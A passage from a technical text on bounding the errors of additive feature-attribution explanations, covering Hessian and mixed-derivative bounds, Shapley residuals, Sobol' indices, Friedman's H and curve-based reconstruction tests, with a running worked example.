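The same bound holds for an expansion about the input, since only the distance between the two points matters.

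In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂, the Hessian has rows (0, 3) and (3, 2) and eigenvalues 1 ± √10, so M is about 4.16. The squared distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is 5, so the bound is 10.4. The true remainder is 10. They are close because the displacement points nearly in the direction of greatest curvature.

For the input (1, −2), the bound is still 10.4, but the remainder is only −2 because the curvature in x₂ contributes 4 and the interaction contributes −6. A small measured remainder is therefore not evidence that the interaction is small.

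The bound also depends on the units. If x₂ were recorded in units a tenth as large, the displacement would be (1, 20) and the bound would rise to 62, while the remainder stayed at 10. Rescaling every feature so that its displacement is 1 avoids this and gives a bound of 11.2 here, whatever the original units were.

The bound certifies the linear estimate. If M holds throughout the box between baseline and input, not just on the line, the bound also covers every masked input. The subset error of the baseline-gradient scores is then at most M/2 times the sum of δᵢ² over the features in S. In the running example, the bound is 2.1 for x₁ alone, 8.3 for x₂ alone and 10.4 for both, while the actual errors are 0, 4 and 10. However, the bound does not separate interactions from curvature. For the additive model 2x₁ + x₂², it is 5 even though the model has no interactions.

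### A bound on the interaction alone

The interaction effect of a pair is the mixed derivative added up over a rectangle, so it cannot exceed the largest mixed derivative times the area:

|J({1, 2})| ≤ max |∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂| · |δ₁| · |δ₂|

In the running example, the bound is 3 · 1 · 2 = 6, which equals the interaction effect because the mixed derivative is constant. Curvature in a single feature does not affect the bound, and neither do the features' units. If the mixed derivative changes sign within the rectangle, the bound is larger than the interaction effect. For x₁x₂(x₂ − 2) at (1, 2), the bound is 4, but the interaction effect is 0.

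The maximum has to be taken over the whole rectangle, not only the line from the baseline to the input. For (x₁ − x₂)⁴ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Hessian is zero everywhere on that line, and the first-order remainder is zero. But the outputs at the rectangle's four corners are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction effect is −2.

With more features, the pairwise bounds also limit the errors of Shapley values with a fixed baseline. Write Bᵢⱼ for the largest |∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ| in the box times |δᵢ| · |δⱼ|. The Shapley value of feature i averages its effect over all orders in which the features can enter. To predict the output for a subset S, we would need the effect that i has when only the earlier features in S are present. The two effects differ because of earlier features outside S, and each such feature j can change the effect of i by at most Bᵢⱼ. Since j comes before i in half of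 the orders,

|e(S)| ≤ ½ Σ Bᵢⱼ, over all i in S and all j outside S

For 20 features, 190 numbers are therefore enough to bound the Shapley errors for all subsets, whatever the order of the interactions.

In the running example, this limits the Shapley error with only x₁ present to 3. At a threshold of 1 the margin is 4, so the bound certifies the approval without running the model on that input. At a threshold of 4 the margin is only 1, and the bound rightly gives no guarantee. Using the Hessian norm instead of the mixed derivative would raise the bound to 4.16, which slightly exceeds the margin of 4 and so could not certify even the first decision.

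The bound can be very loose for high-order interactions. For the product of 20 features that all go from 0 to 1, every mixed derivative reaches 1 somewhere in the box, so the bound for a subset of ten features is ½ · 10 · 10 = 50. The actual Shapley error is 0.5.

### The attributed remainder

Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound a different quantity. Their lemma splits the scores of any complete, sensitive and linear method into the slopes at a point p times the displacement, plus the attribution of the remainder R. Their Theorem 2.1 limits the length of the second part:

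‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L · d · M / 2

Here d is the number of features, M is the largest Hessian norm anywhere in the cube [0, 1]^d where the features lie, and L is a constant for the attribution method. If the outputs of two models differ by at most ε everywhere in the cube, the difference between their score vectors at x has length at most Lε. The theorem requires that such an L exists and that the model is twice continuously differentiable.

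The bound follows in two steps. No two points of the cube are more than √d apart, so the Hessian-norm bound gives |R| ≤ dM/2 everywhere. A linear method gives the zero function zero scores, so the length of R's score vector is at most L times the size of R.

To apply the theorem to the running example, we have to rescale x₂ to run from 0 to 1, which raises M to 11.2. The Shapley value for two features has L = 2, so the bound is 22.4. With p at the baseline, the actual attribution of the remainder is (3, 7), whose length is 7.6.

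The factor d matters most for images. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the bound is about 75,000 · L · M. Even with L = 1, M would have to be below 0.000013 for the bound to fall below 1. Replacing d, the squared distance between opposite corners of the cube, with the actual squared distance between two images tightens the bound for most pairs, but sometimes only slightly. If a photograph's squared pixel values average a quarter, its squared distance from a black baseline is d/4, and the bound is only 4 times smaller.

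The bound can remain useful when d is large, because M can shrink as d grows. If a model outputs the square of an image's average brightness, M is 2/d, so dM/2 equals 1 at any resolution. This is also the true remainder between a black and a white image. The bound becomes weak when the output can curve sharply as a few pixels change, because M then stays the same while d grows.

Integrated Gradients does not satisfy the condition on L, although Taimeskhanov and Garreau present the theorem as a generalisation of earlier findings about Integrated Gradients and similar methods. One example is the function ε · sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Its output never exceeds ε in magnitude, but its Integrated Gradients scores are εk and −εk. These scores grow without limit as k increases, so no finite L exists.

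Fortunately, Integrated Gradients has a simpler bound of its own. With p at the baseline, the gradient of R at the point b + tδ is at most M · t · ‖δ‖ in length. Averaging over t and multiplying by the displacements gives

‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ ½ · M · ‖δ‖ · max |δᵢ|

Within the unit cube, this is at most M√d/2. For the photograph, the factor drops from about 75,000 to 194, and no L is needed. In the running example, with its original units, the bound is 9.3, again compared with 7.6.

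### Attributions of learned concepts

Some explanations score concepts, such as "wheels" or "striped texture", instead of pixels. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) covers concepts that an algorithm finds in a network's internal activations. An encoder turns the activations into a short list C(x) of concept values, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from that list. The rest of the network then computes an output from the reconstruction.

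This adds a second source of error, because the scores explain the reconstructed model, which may disagree with the original one. Kůr and colleagues therefore bound the total error by a sum:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The attribution error is the difference between the original output and the sum of a constant and the scores. The fidelity error is the difference between the original output and the reconstructed output. It is at most the reconstruction error times L_g, the steepest slope of the rest of the network. The additivity error is the difference between the reconstructed output and that sum. All of these errors are root-mean-square values over many inputs.

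If the reconstructed output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant, the additivity error is zero. Otherwise curvature limits it. For one input, the proof gives

|additivity error| ≤ M · ‖C(x)‖²

where M now bounds how fast the gradient changes as the concept values change. This is twice the Hessian-norm bound, because the proof applies that bound twice. It first compares the output with a linear approximation, and then compares each score with its term in the approximation. The theorem covers occlusion, gradient times input and *insertion*, which scores each concept by its effect when it is added to the baseline alone.

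If the two features of the running example were concepts, the bound would be 4.16 · 5 = 20.8. Insertion scores are 2 and 4, which add up to 6 instead of 12. Occlusion scores add up to 18, so both methods are off by 6, while gradient times input is off by 10. For gradient times input, the second comparison is exact by definition, so half the bound, 10.4, applies. For insertion, the sum omits only the interaction, so the sum of the pairwise bounds Bᵢⱼ also applies, and it is exactly 6. The curvature bound is looser because it also includes the curvature of each concept's own effect, which insertion already captures.

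Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 25,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three random seeds. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods. Four of the methods used decoders that were linear up to a constant, and their additivity error was below 0.00002, compared with a fidelity error of about 6. The total error therefore equalled the fidelity error, and the first bound was exact. They took the activations from points in the network after which only averaging and a linear layer remain, so with a linear decoder the concepts could not interact. The result therefore agrees with the theory but doesn't test the curvature term. The bound that uses the reconstruction error was looser, at about 4 times the actual fidelity error just before the final layer and 10 times after the last residual stage.

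The fifth method had a nonlinear decoder. The table shows the results after the last residual stage.

| Concepts | Estimated bound on total error | Additivity error, insertion | Additivity error, occlusion | Additivity error, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,281 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 2,381 | 2.34 | 2.92 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 2,749 | 3.49 | 4.20 | 0.06 |

Across all settings with this decoder, the total error was between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent of the bound. Using more concepts improved the reconstruction but increased the additivity error of insertion and occlusion. With occlusion, the total error fell below the fidelity error because the additivity and fidelity errors partly cancelled.

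Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that their M is only an estimate. They took the largest change in gradient among sampled pairs of nearby points, which can miss the true maximum. A deeper problem is that their nonlinear decoder contains ReLU units, so its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on, and two points on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close together. If the theorem's region includes any such jump, no finite M exists and 2,281 is not a bound.

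### Models with kinks

The second-derivative bounds can fail badly for a function with a kink, such as f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This function is zero until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 and then rises with slope 1 in each feature. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The Hessian is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it does not exist. Someone who computes Hessians at random points will almost surely find M = 0 and conclude that the model has no remainder and no interaction. But f is 1 at the input and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and the baseline, so J = 1. The gradient at the baseline is zero, so the first-order remainder is also 1.

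All the interaction is on the kink. For any x₁ between 0 and 1, as x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the slope in x₁ jumps from 0 to 1 at x₂ = 1 − x₁. Integrating these jumps over x₁ from 0 to 1 gives 1. An ordinary integral of the mixed derivative leaves out the jumps.

The Hessian-norm bound can still be used where the second derivative is undefined at some points, as long as the gradient has a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much it can change per unit of distance. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives the example of the ELU, an activation function that equals z for positive z and α(e^z − 1) for negative z. With the usual setting α = 1, its second derivative is undefined at zero, but its slope changes continuously and never faster than at rate 1. The gradient of the ReLU has no Lipschitz constant.

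One remedy is to replace each ReLU with *softplus*, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The replacement changes both the interaction and the bounds:

| β | J of the smoothed model | Mixed-derivative bound on J | Hessian-norm bound on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 25 | 50 |

A small β gives tight bounds, but for a model with a much weaker interaction than the original. Increasing β brings the model closer to the original but eventually makes the bounds too loose to be useful. A bound for the original model must also account for the difference between the two functions. Softplus exceeds the ReLU by at most ln 2/β, so the two interaction effects differ by at most 2 ln 2/β. Adding this to the mixed-derivative bound β/4 gives a valid bound for the ReLU model, which is only 1.18 at β ≈ 2.4.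 This correction is harder to compute in a deep network because later layers can amplify the differences made in earlier ones.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest a similar way to extend their theorem to ReLU networks. They average the network over small neighbourhoods and let the neighbourhoods shrink. The smoothed networks converge to the original, and under mild conditions so do their attributions. This argument may carry attributions over to ReLU networks, but it provides no finite bound on them, because M must grow without limit for any network with a real kink. If M stayed finite in the limit, the original network's gradient would change continuously.

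The four-corner difference needs no derivatives and gives J = 1 exactly for this input, baseline and pair of features. Estimating the mixed derivative from small differences is less reliable. If a small square with sides of length h lies entirely on one side of the kink, the estimate is 0. If the kink runs along the square's diagonal, the estimate is 1/h, which depends more on the step size than on the model.

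A bound on slopes works better. The interaction effect of a pair is the change in the slope in x₁ between the baseline and input values of x₂, added up over the movement of x₁. Its magnitude therefore cannot exceed |δ₁| times the difference between the largest and smallest slope in x₁ on the rectangle. The slope ranges from 0 to 1 in the ReLU example, which gives a bound of 1, and from 2 to 8 in the running example, which gives 6. Both bounds equal the exact interaction effect. The method needs only limits on first derivatives, which exist for any finite ReLU network.

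### Certified curvature constants

For a smooth network, computing the Hessian at many points gives only a lower bound on M, since the maximum may lie between those points. A certificate requires an upper bound that holds at every point, which researchers derive from the network's weights.

Entesari and colleagues' method rests on a rule for one function applied after another. Suppose the inner function has slope at most s₁ and curvature at most c₁, and the outer function has slope at most s₂ and curvature at most c₂. Curvature here means the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The combined function then has curvature at most

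s₂ · c₁ + c₂ · s₁²

The first term is the inner function's curvature multiplied by the outer function's slope. The second is the outer function's curvature multiplied twice by the inner function's slope, once for each direction of the second derivative. Applying the rule layer by layer gives a constant for the whole network.

For the model σ(x₁ + x₂), the sum has slope √2 and no curvature, and the logistic function has curvature at most 0.096. The rule gives M = 0.192, which is exact. At the input (2, 3), the Hessian-norm bound on the size of the remainder is 1.25, and the true remainder is −0.76. The mixed-derivative bound on the size of the interaction effect is 0.58, and the true effect is −0.34.

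The constants grow quickly with depth. Ten layers that each have slope 1 and curvature 1 give a total of 10. With slope 2 and the same curvature, the total is 523,776. The true curvature may be far smaller, because the rule covers the worst case, where every layer stretches its input as much as possible and all the stretching lines up. Entesari and colleagues reduce the excess by using better estimates for the slopes of several layers together. They also build networks from layers with slope at most 1, so the curvatures add up. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses such layers to bound Hessians in control problems.

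*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives an earlier formula of this kind, but the version in the main text omits a factor for the width of each layer, which appears only in the proof. According to the appendix, the discrepancy is inconsequential because the paper only aims to reduce curvature during training. It would matter for a certificate, since the term for a layer with 1,000 units would change by a factor of 1,000.

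The linear estimate for one input does not require a constant that holds everywhere, because the Hessian-norm bound only compares gradients along the line with the gradient at the expansion point. Entesari and colleagues define an *anchored* Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two points being compared. In the logistic example, anchoring at the baseline lowers the bound on the remainder from 1.25 to 0.95. In experiments with handwritten digits, anchoring also gave considerably lower constants for networks of several depths. An anchored constant A at the baseline also bounds the interaction effect J, but less tightly than the mixed derivative does. The linear terms cancel in the four-corner difference, leaving only the first-order remainders at three corners, so |J| is at most A‖δ‖². In the logistic example, this bound is 1.9, compared with 0.58 from the mixed derivative.

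Certified constants can be useful if training keeps them small. Entesari and colleagues added the curvature bound as a penalty to the training loss of image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the bounds prove that no perturbation of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14, changes a correct classification. One six-layer network had a certified accuracy of 52 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 62 per cent. The same network trained without the penalty had a certified accuracy of 0. Ordinary accuracy fell more for a convolutional network, from 80 to 61 per cent.

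At this distance the certificates are fairly tight. In a separate test on a similar model, they proved that at least 47.16 per cent of images were classified robustly, and known failures showed that the true figure was at most 49.74 per cent. But attributions usually cover much greater distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a uniform mid-grey image is about 28 from a black baseline, almost 200 times the size of the perturbations. The remainder bound grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 38,500 times larger for the grey image.

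Dividing a large region into pieces and bounding each piece separately can tighten the overall bound. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) does this to find which outputs a network can reach. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) report how many pieces were needed for a network that steers a simulated quadrotor and has six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. For ten time steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the first-order method needed about 908,000 pieces. Using the Hessian, with a certified limit on how fast it changes, reduced this to about 120,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the number of pieces fell from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the running time hardly changed. Even the smaller counts are discouraging for images, which have thousands of inputs.

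Entesari and Fazlyab also compare these bounds with the simplest one, which uses only the network's steepest slope. Far from the expansion point, the simple bound is tighter because it grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square. The same reasoning applies to the first-order remainder. If the slope never exceeds s, the output change and its linear estimate are each at most s‖δ‖ in magnitude, so the remainder is at most 2s‖δ‖. This bound is smaller than the Hessian-norm bound once the distance exceeds 4s/M, and it also holds for ReLU networks if the gradient exists at the expansion point.

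For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, certified constants are still very loose. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies how the effects of removing two transformer components interact. It derives a curvature constant for one normalisation step followed by the feed-forward part of a layer. On five small transformers trained on an artificial task, none of 1,200 sampled curvatures exceeded the constant, which was 650 to 2,400 times the largest. Some of this gap may come from the sampling, because random directions in a high-dimensional space rarely include the one with the greatest curvature.

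Attention is harder to bound because its slope has no global limit. Khemais therefore bounds an attention head's slope at the activations from a particular run, for a change at one earlier token. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model, this bound held at all 12 places tested and was 12 to 111 times the measured value. A version that replaces most of the measured activations with limits computed from the weights was typically 170,000 times too large. Khemais did not combine the bounds across layers, and warns that multiplying them could make the result uninformative after a few layers.

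## Measuring the non-additive part of a model

A worst-case bound covers every subset of features, including subsets that nobody asks about. The average error of a list of scores is easier to estimate. The average can be over the subsets of features at one input, or over the inputs the model receives in practice. Either average can be small while the error in a particular case is large.

### The Shapley value as a regression

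An additive explanation predicts the output of every masked input, so a regression that minimises the squared subset errors can supply its scores. With the right weights, this regression returns the Shapley value, a result that Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. The quantity to minimise is

Σ w(S) · e(S)², with w(S) = 1 / [N(s) · s · (n − s)]

where e(S) is the subset error, s is the number of features in S and N(s) is the number of subsets of that size. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero. These infinite weights force the explanation to be exact at the baseline and at the input, and exactness at the input is completeness.

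In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂ at (1, 2), only the two single-feature subsets remain, and they have equal weight. Completeness requires φ₂ = 12 − φ₁, so the sum of squared errors is (2 − φ₁)² + (φ₁ − 8)². This sum is smallest at φ₁ = 5, which gives the familiar scores of 5 and 7 and an error of −3 on each subset.

The weights are very uneven when there are many features. With 20 features, a subset of one feature weighs about 48,600 times as much as a subset of ten. Together, the 184,756 subsets of ten weigh only about a fifth as much as the 20 subsets of one. The Shapley value therefore mainly fits the effects of adding a few features to the baseline or removing a few from the input, and errors on subsets with about half the features have little influence on it.

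### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use a different regression to identify which scores to treat with suspicion. It fits changes in the output instead of the outputs themselves. The masked inputs can be represented as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one feature. Each edge represents the change in output when that feature is added.

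To examine feature i, Kumar and colleagues keep the values on the edges where i enters and set all the others to zero. They then fit one number to each corner by least squares, so that the differences along the edges match the resulting edge values as closely as possible. The number at the full corner minus the number at the empty corner is the Shapley value of i. The part of the edge values that the fit misses, one number per edge, is the *Shapley residual* of i.

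For x₁ in the running example, the best corner numbers are 0 at the baseline, 3.5 with only x₁ present, −1.5 with only x₂ present and 5 with both.

| Edge | Target | Fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ enters first | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| x₁ enters second | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ enters first | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ enters second | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The residual vector has length 3. With two features, the length is always |J|/2, so here the residual carries the same information as the interaction effect. With more features, it combines all the interactions of feature i into one measure. It is zero exactly when i adds the same amount to the output no matter which other features are present. A large residual means the score averages effects that differ between contexts.

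The residual of a set of features can identify which features interact, unlike the residual of a single feature. Kumar and colleagues compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). All the Shapley values are 1 in both models, but in the second model only x₂ and x₃ have non-zero residuals. These residuals add up to zero on every edge, which shows that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

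Another example from Kumar and colleagues is a small decision tree that uses the hour and the light level to predict whether an office is occupied. The average predicted probability is 0.24. Learning only that the light reads 320 raises it to 0.40, and learning only that the hour is 10 raises it to 0.25. With both known, it drops to 0.01. So the light reading adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when the hour is 10. The light reading's Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.04, which makes it look irrelevant, but its residual has length 0.20. Their text gives the final prediction as 0.25, but the differences in their diagram fit only 0.01.

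Computing the residual exactly for n features requires the model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, so the method can handle at most 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues intend the residual as a warning to accompany a Shapley value. They did not test it on users, so it is unclear whether people would understand the warning.

### Functional ANOVA and Sobol' indices

Averages over inputs require a distribution of inputs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the running example are independent and uniform between 0 and 2. The functional ANOVA splits the model into a mean, a main effect for each feature and an interaction component for each larger set:

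f₀ = E[f]
fᵢ = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀
fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

and so on, where E[f | xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of xᵢ. When the features are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The *Sobol' index* of a component is its share of that total.

| Component | Formula | Variance | Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | 5(x₁ − 1) | 8.33 | 46.9% |
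| Main effect of x₂ | x₂² + 3x₂ − 13/3 | 8.42 | 47.4% |
| Interaction | 3(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) | 1.00 | 5.6% |

The output variance is 17.76, of which the interaction contributes 1. The non-additive share, the fraction of the variance that no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce, is therefore 5.6 per cent.

A feature's *total* Sobol' index adds up all the components that contain it. If the total index is much larger than the main-effect index, the feature acts mostly through interactions. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no main effect but a strong total effect, because it interacted with latitude and longitude.

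### Why a small global share supports no local claim

Interaction accounts for half of the change in the running example's output between (0, 0) and (1, 2), even though 94.4 per cent of the model's variance is additive. The variance figure alone would make one curve per feature seem a safe explanation. The best additive approximation of the model is the sum of its mean and two main effects, and the approximation's errors at the four corners show how both figures can be correct.

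| Input | Output | Additive summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| (1, 2) | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The summary is exact at the explained input because x₁ = 1 is the average value of x₁, but it underestimates the effect of removing x₁. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 8, while the summary predicts a drop of 5. The errors at the corners combine to 0 − 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. This is the interaction effect, and the errors of any additive function would combine to the same value. The global share mostly reflects typical inputs, which lie closer to the middle of the range, where the interaction component is small.

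The share limits how often large errors can occur. The summary's mean squared error is 1, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is wrong by 2 or more on at most a quarter of inputs. The true figure is about 6 per cent, but the share does not show which inputs these are.

Rare combinations make the gap much wider. Suppose a credit model takes 100 points off when an applicant has both of two independent conditions, each of which affects one applicant in a hundred. If scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, this interaction accounts for 0.04 per cent of the variance. An auditor who looked only at the share of variance would call the model additive, and one applicant in 10,000 would receive an explanation that misdescribes a 100-point penalty.

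The non-additive share also depends heavily on the range chosen for the inputs, even when the function stays the same. If the inputs of the running example are uniform between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 2, the interaction variance is still 1, but the main effects shrink and the share rises to 41 per cent.

Enouen and Liu suggest testing SHAP explanations by training a generalized additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they say, the explanations can generally be trusted, and if not, users should be wary. The warning is sound, as long as the additive model had a fair chance to fit. But accuracy is an average, so matching it doesn't show that every individual explanation can be trusted, and the credit model would pass this test easily.

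### Friedman's H

An analyst who suspects a particular pair of features can measure that pair alone. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from partial dependence, which is the average prediction when one or more features take fixed values and the others keep the values they have in the data. Let Fⱼ, Fₖ and Fⱼₖ be the partial dependence on feature j, on feature k and on both, each shifted to average zero. Then

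H²ⱼₖ = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

where the sums run over the observations. H² is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that two separate curves miss. In the running example the pair is the whole model, so H² is again 5.6 per cent.

The denominator of H contains only the pair's own effect, so H can be large for a pair that barely affects the output. For 10x₃ + 0.1(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), with all features uniform between 0 and 2, H for x₁ and x₂ is 1, the maximum, although their interaction accounts for only 0.003 per cent of the output variance. Friedman and Popescu recommend dividing by the variation of the whole model when the aim is to find influential interactions.

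A fitted model usually shows some interaction by chance. To find out how much, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to create artificial data without interactions, and train the full model on these data. Repeating this gives the values of H expected by chance. They tested the procedure on 5,000 artificial observations with 100 features, of which eight mattered. They correctly found a joint interaction of the first three features and a separate one between the fourth and fifth, and no interactions among the other features they examined.

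When features are correlated, a model can learn interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. If two features are nearly equal, the model can represent a nonlinear effect of one as a product of both and fit the training data almost equally well. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and change how they train their trees to discourage them. An explanation of the model itself should treat them like any other interaction, because the model's outputs for masked inputs depend on them.

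### Bounds from mixed derivatives

The variance that a pair contributes can also come directly from four-corner differences. Draw two inputs x and z independently, and swap features i and j between them while the remaining features keep their values from x. Roustant, in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for interactions*, gives the formula, which goes back to earlier work by Liu and Owen:

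variance of all components containing i and j = ¼ · average of [f(xᵢ, xⱼ) − f(xᵢ, zⱼ) − f(zᵢ, xⱼ) + f(zᵢ, zⱼ)]²

In the running example, the difference is 3(x₁ − z₁)(x₂ − z₂). Its mean square is 4, and a quarter of that is 1, as before. The global measure is therefore an average of squared interaction effects over random baselines and inputs.

A bound on this variance follows from the mixed derivative. Its main ingredient is the *Poincaré inequality*, which states that a function with a small slope cannot vary much. If h(X) averages zero, then

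E[h(X)²] ≤ C · E[h′(X)²]

where the constant C depends only on the distribution of X. For a uniform distribution on an interval of length L, the best constant is L²/π². For a normal distribution, it is the variance. Roustant, Fruth and colleagues (2014), in *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening*, apply the inequality twice, first in xᵢ and then in xⱼ, and obtain

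variance of all components containing i and j ≤ Cᵢ · Cⱼ · E[(∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²]

The two features in the running example each have C = 4/π², and the mixed derivative is 3 everywhere, so the bound is (4/π²)² · 9 ≈ 1.48, compared with a true variance of 1. The bound exceeds the variance because the inequality for uniform inputs is exact for a cosine, while the interaction's factors, x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1, are linear. With normal inputs the inequality is exact for linear functions, so the bound for this model would be exact too.

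The choice of constant matters more. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) stresses that the usefulness of such bounds depends strongly on how accurate the one-dimensional inequality is. Roustant lists a constant that works for any continuous distribution, but in the uniform case it equals L², almost ten times the best value. The bound multiplies the two constants, so for the running example it would be 144, eight times the variance of the entire output.

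Roustant tested the bound on a function of six features, a cosine of three features plus a sine of the other three. Nine of the 15 pairs do not interact, and the bound was zero for all nine. For the other six, the true shares of the variance were between 4 and 8 per cent, and the bounds were 2 to 2.5 times as large. The bound is therefore good for discarding pairs, but Roustant warns against ranking interactions by it, since it may be looser for one pair than for another. The corresponding bound for single features has the same problem. In this example, it was 0.329 for both the first and sixth features, but their true total indices were 0.231 and 0.256.

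The bound also takes little computation if the software returns gradients together with outputs. Estimating the mixed derivatives of all pairs of 20 features then takes 21 gradient computations per sampled input, instead of the 211 model runs needed when it returns only outputs.

This bound fails for functions with kinks, as do the Hessian bounds for one input. When x₁ and x₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, exactly 20 per cent of the variance of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) comes from interaction, yet a bound estimated from sampled mixed derivatives would be zero.

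### Explanations as predictors

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure the non-additive part of a model by testing how well explanations reconstruct its outputs, which they argue a good account of the model's use of its features should allow. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves at inputs the explanation did not cover, and compute R², the fraction of the variance in the model's predictions that the sum reproduces. An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a negative value means the sum does worse than always predicting the average. They fit only a constant, because a flexible fit could recover information that the explanation did not contain.

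Two of the four methods Selbæk and Hammer compare, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), already produce curves. ALE measures output changes within narrow intervals of a feature and adds them up along its range. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, which give separate scores for each input, they plot each feature's scores against its values and average the scores in 20 bins.

They also describe a shortcut that fails, which is to predict the output at a new input by averaging the total SHAP scores of nearby inputs. By completeness, each total equals the model's output minus the average output, however the method divides it among the features. Invented scores with the same totals would give equally good predictions, so the accuracy of the predictions would not measure anything about the explanation.

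They prove that when features are independent, the mean plus the centred partial-dependence curves is the additive approximation of the model with the smallest mean squared error. The proof uses the functional ANOVA. Under independence, each centred curve is a main effect, and every interaction component is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, so changing the curves cannot recover any of the interaction variance. The R² of the summed curves is one minus the non-additive share, 94.4 per cent in the running example, and no other additive explanation can exceed it, including one that multiplies the curves by fitted coefficients.

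Selbæk and Hammer tested these claims on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with four types of model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, small neural networks and support vector machines. As the theorem predicts, partial dependence beat SHAP every time on the five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. The order was different on the real datasets.

| Method | R² with curves as they are | R² with fitted coefficients |
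|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets. The explanation scored above the R² of the partial-dependence sum, which was supposed to be an upper limit, in 48 per cent of the combinations of real dataset, model and method other than partial dependence. That figure counts an excess of any size, and sampling noise can produce small ones, but SHAP's average lead of 0.096 is too large to dismiss as noise.

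The binning step could have given SHAP an unfair advantage, since partial dependence does not need it. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions without using any explanation method. With fitted coefficients, this reached 0.781 on average, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence, although the difference from ALE was not statistically clear. LIME's low score is largely due to its fitting procedure, which shrinks the scores it gives to features towards zero. Rescaling them with one coefficient per feature recovers most of the loss.

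They also scored the predictors against the true outcomes in the classification datasets, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The original models reached 0.917, an additive model trained directly on the outcomes 0.900, and the sum of the SHAP curves 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer take this as mild support for combining a complex model with additive explanations. However, the same SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variance in the models' predictions, so a summary can rank cases almost as well as the model and still be wrong about the model's output for many of them.

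### Why correlated features break the ceiling

The theorem requires independence because partial dependence doesn't account for how features occur together. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. To compute the partial dependence curve for x₁, we hold x₁ fixed and average f over all values of x₂. The average of x₂ is zero, so the curve is flat, and so is the curve for x₂. Their sum explains none of the variance, which is correct if the features are independent, because the model is then entirely interaction.

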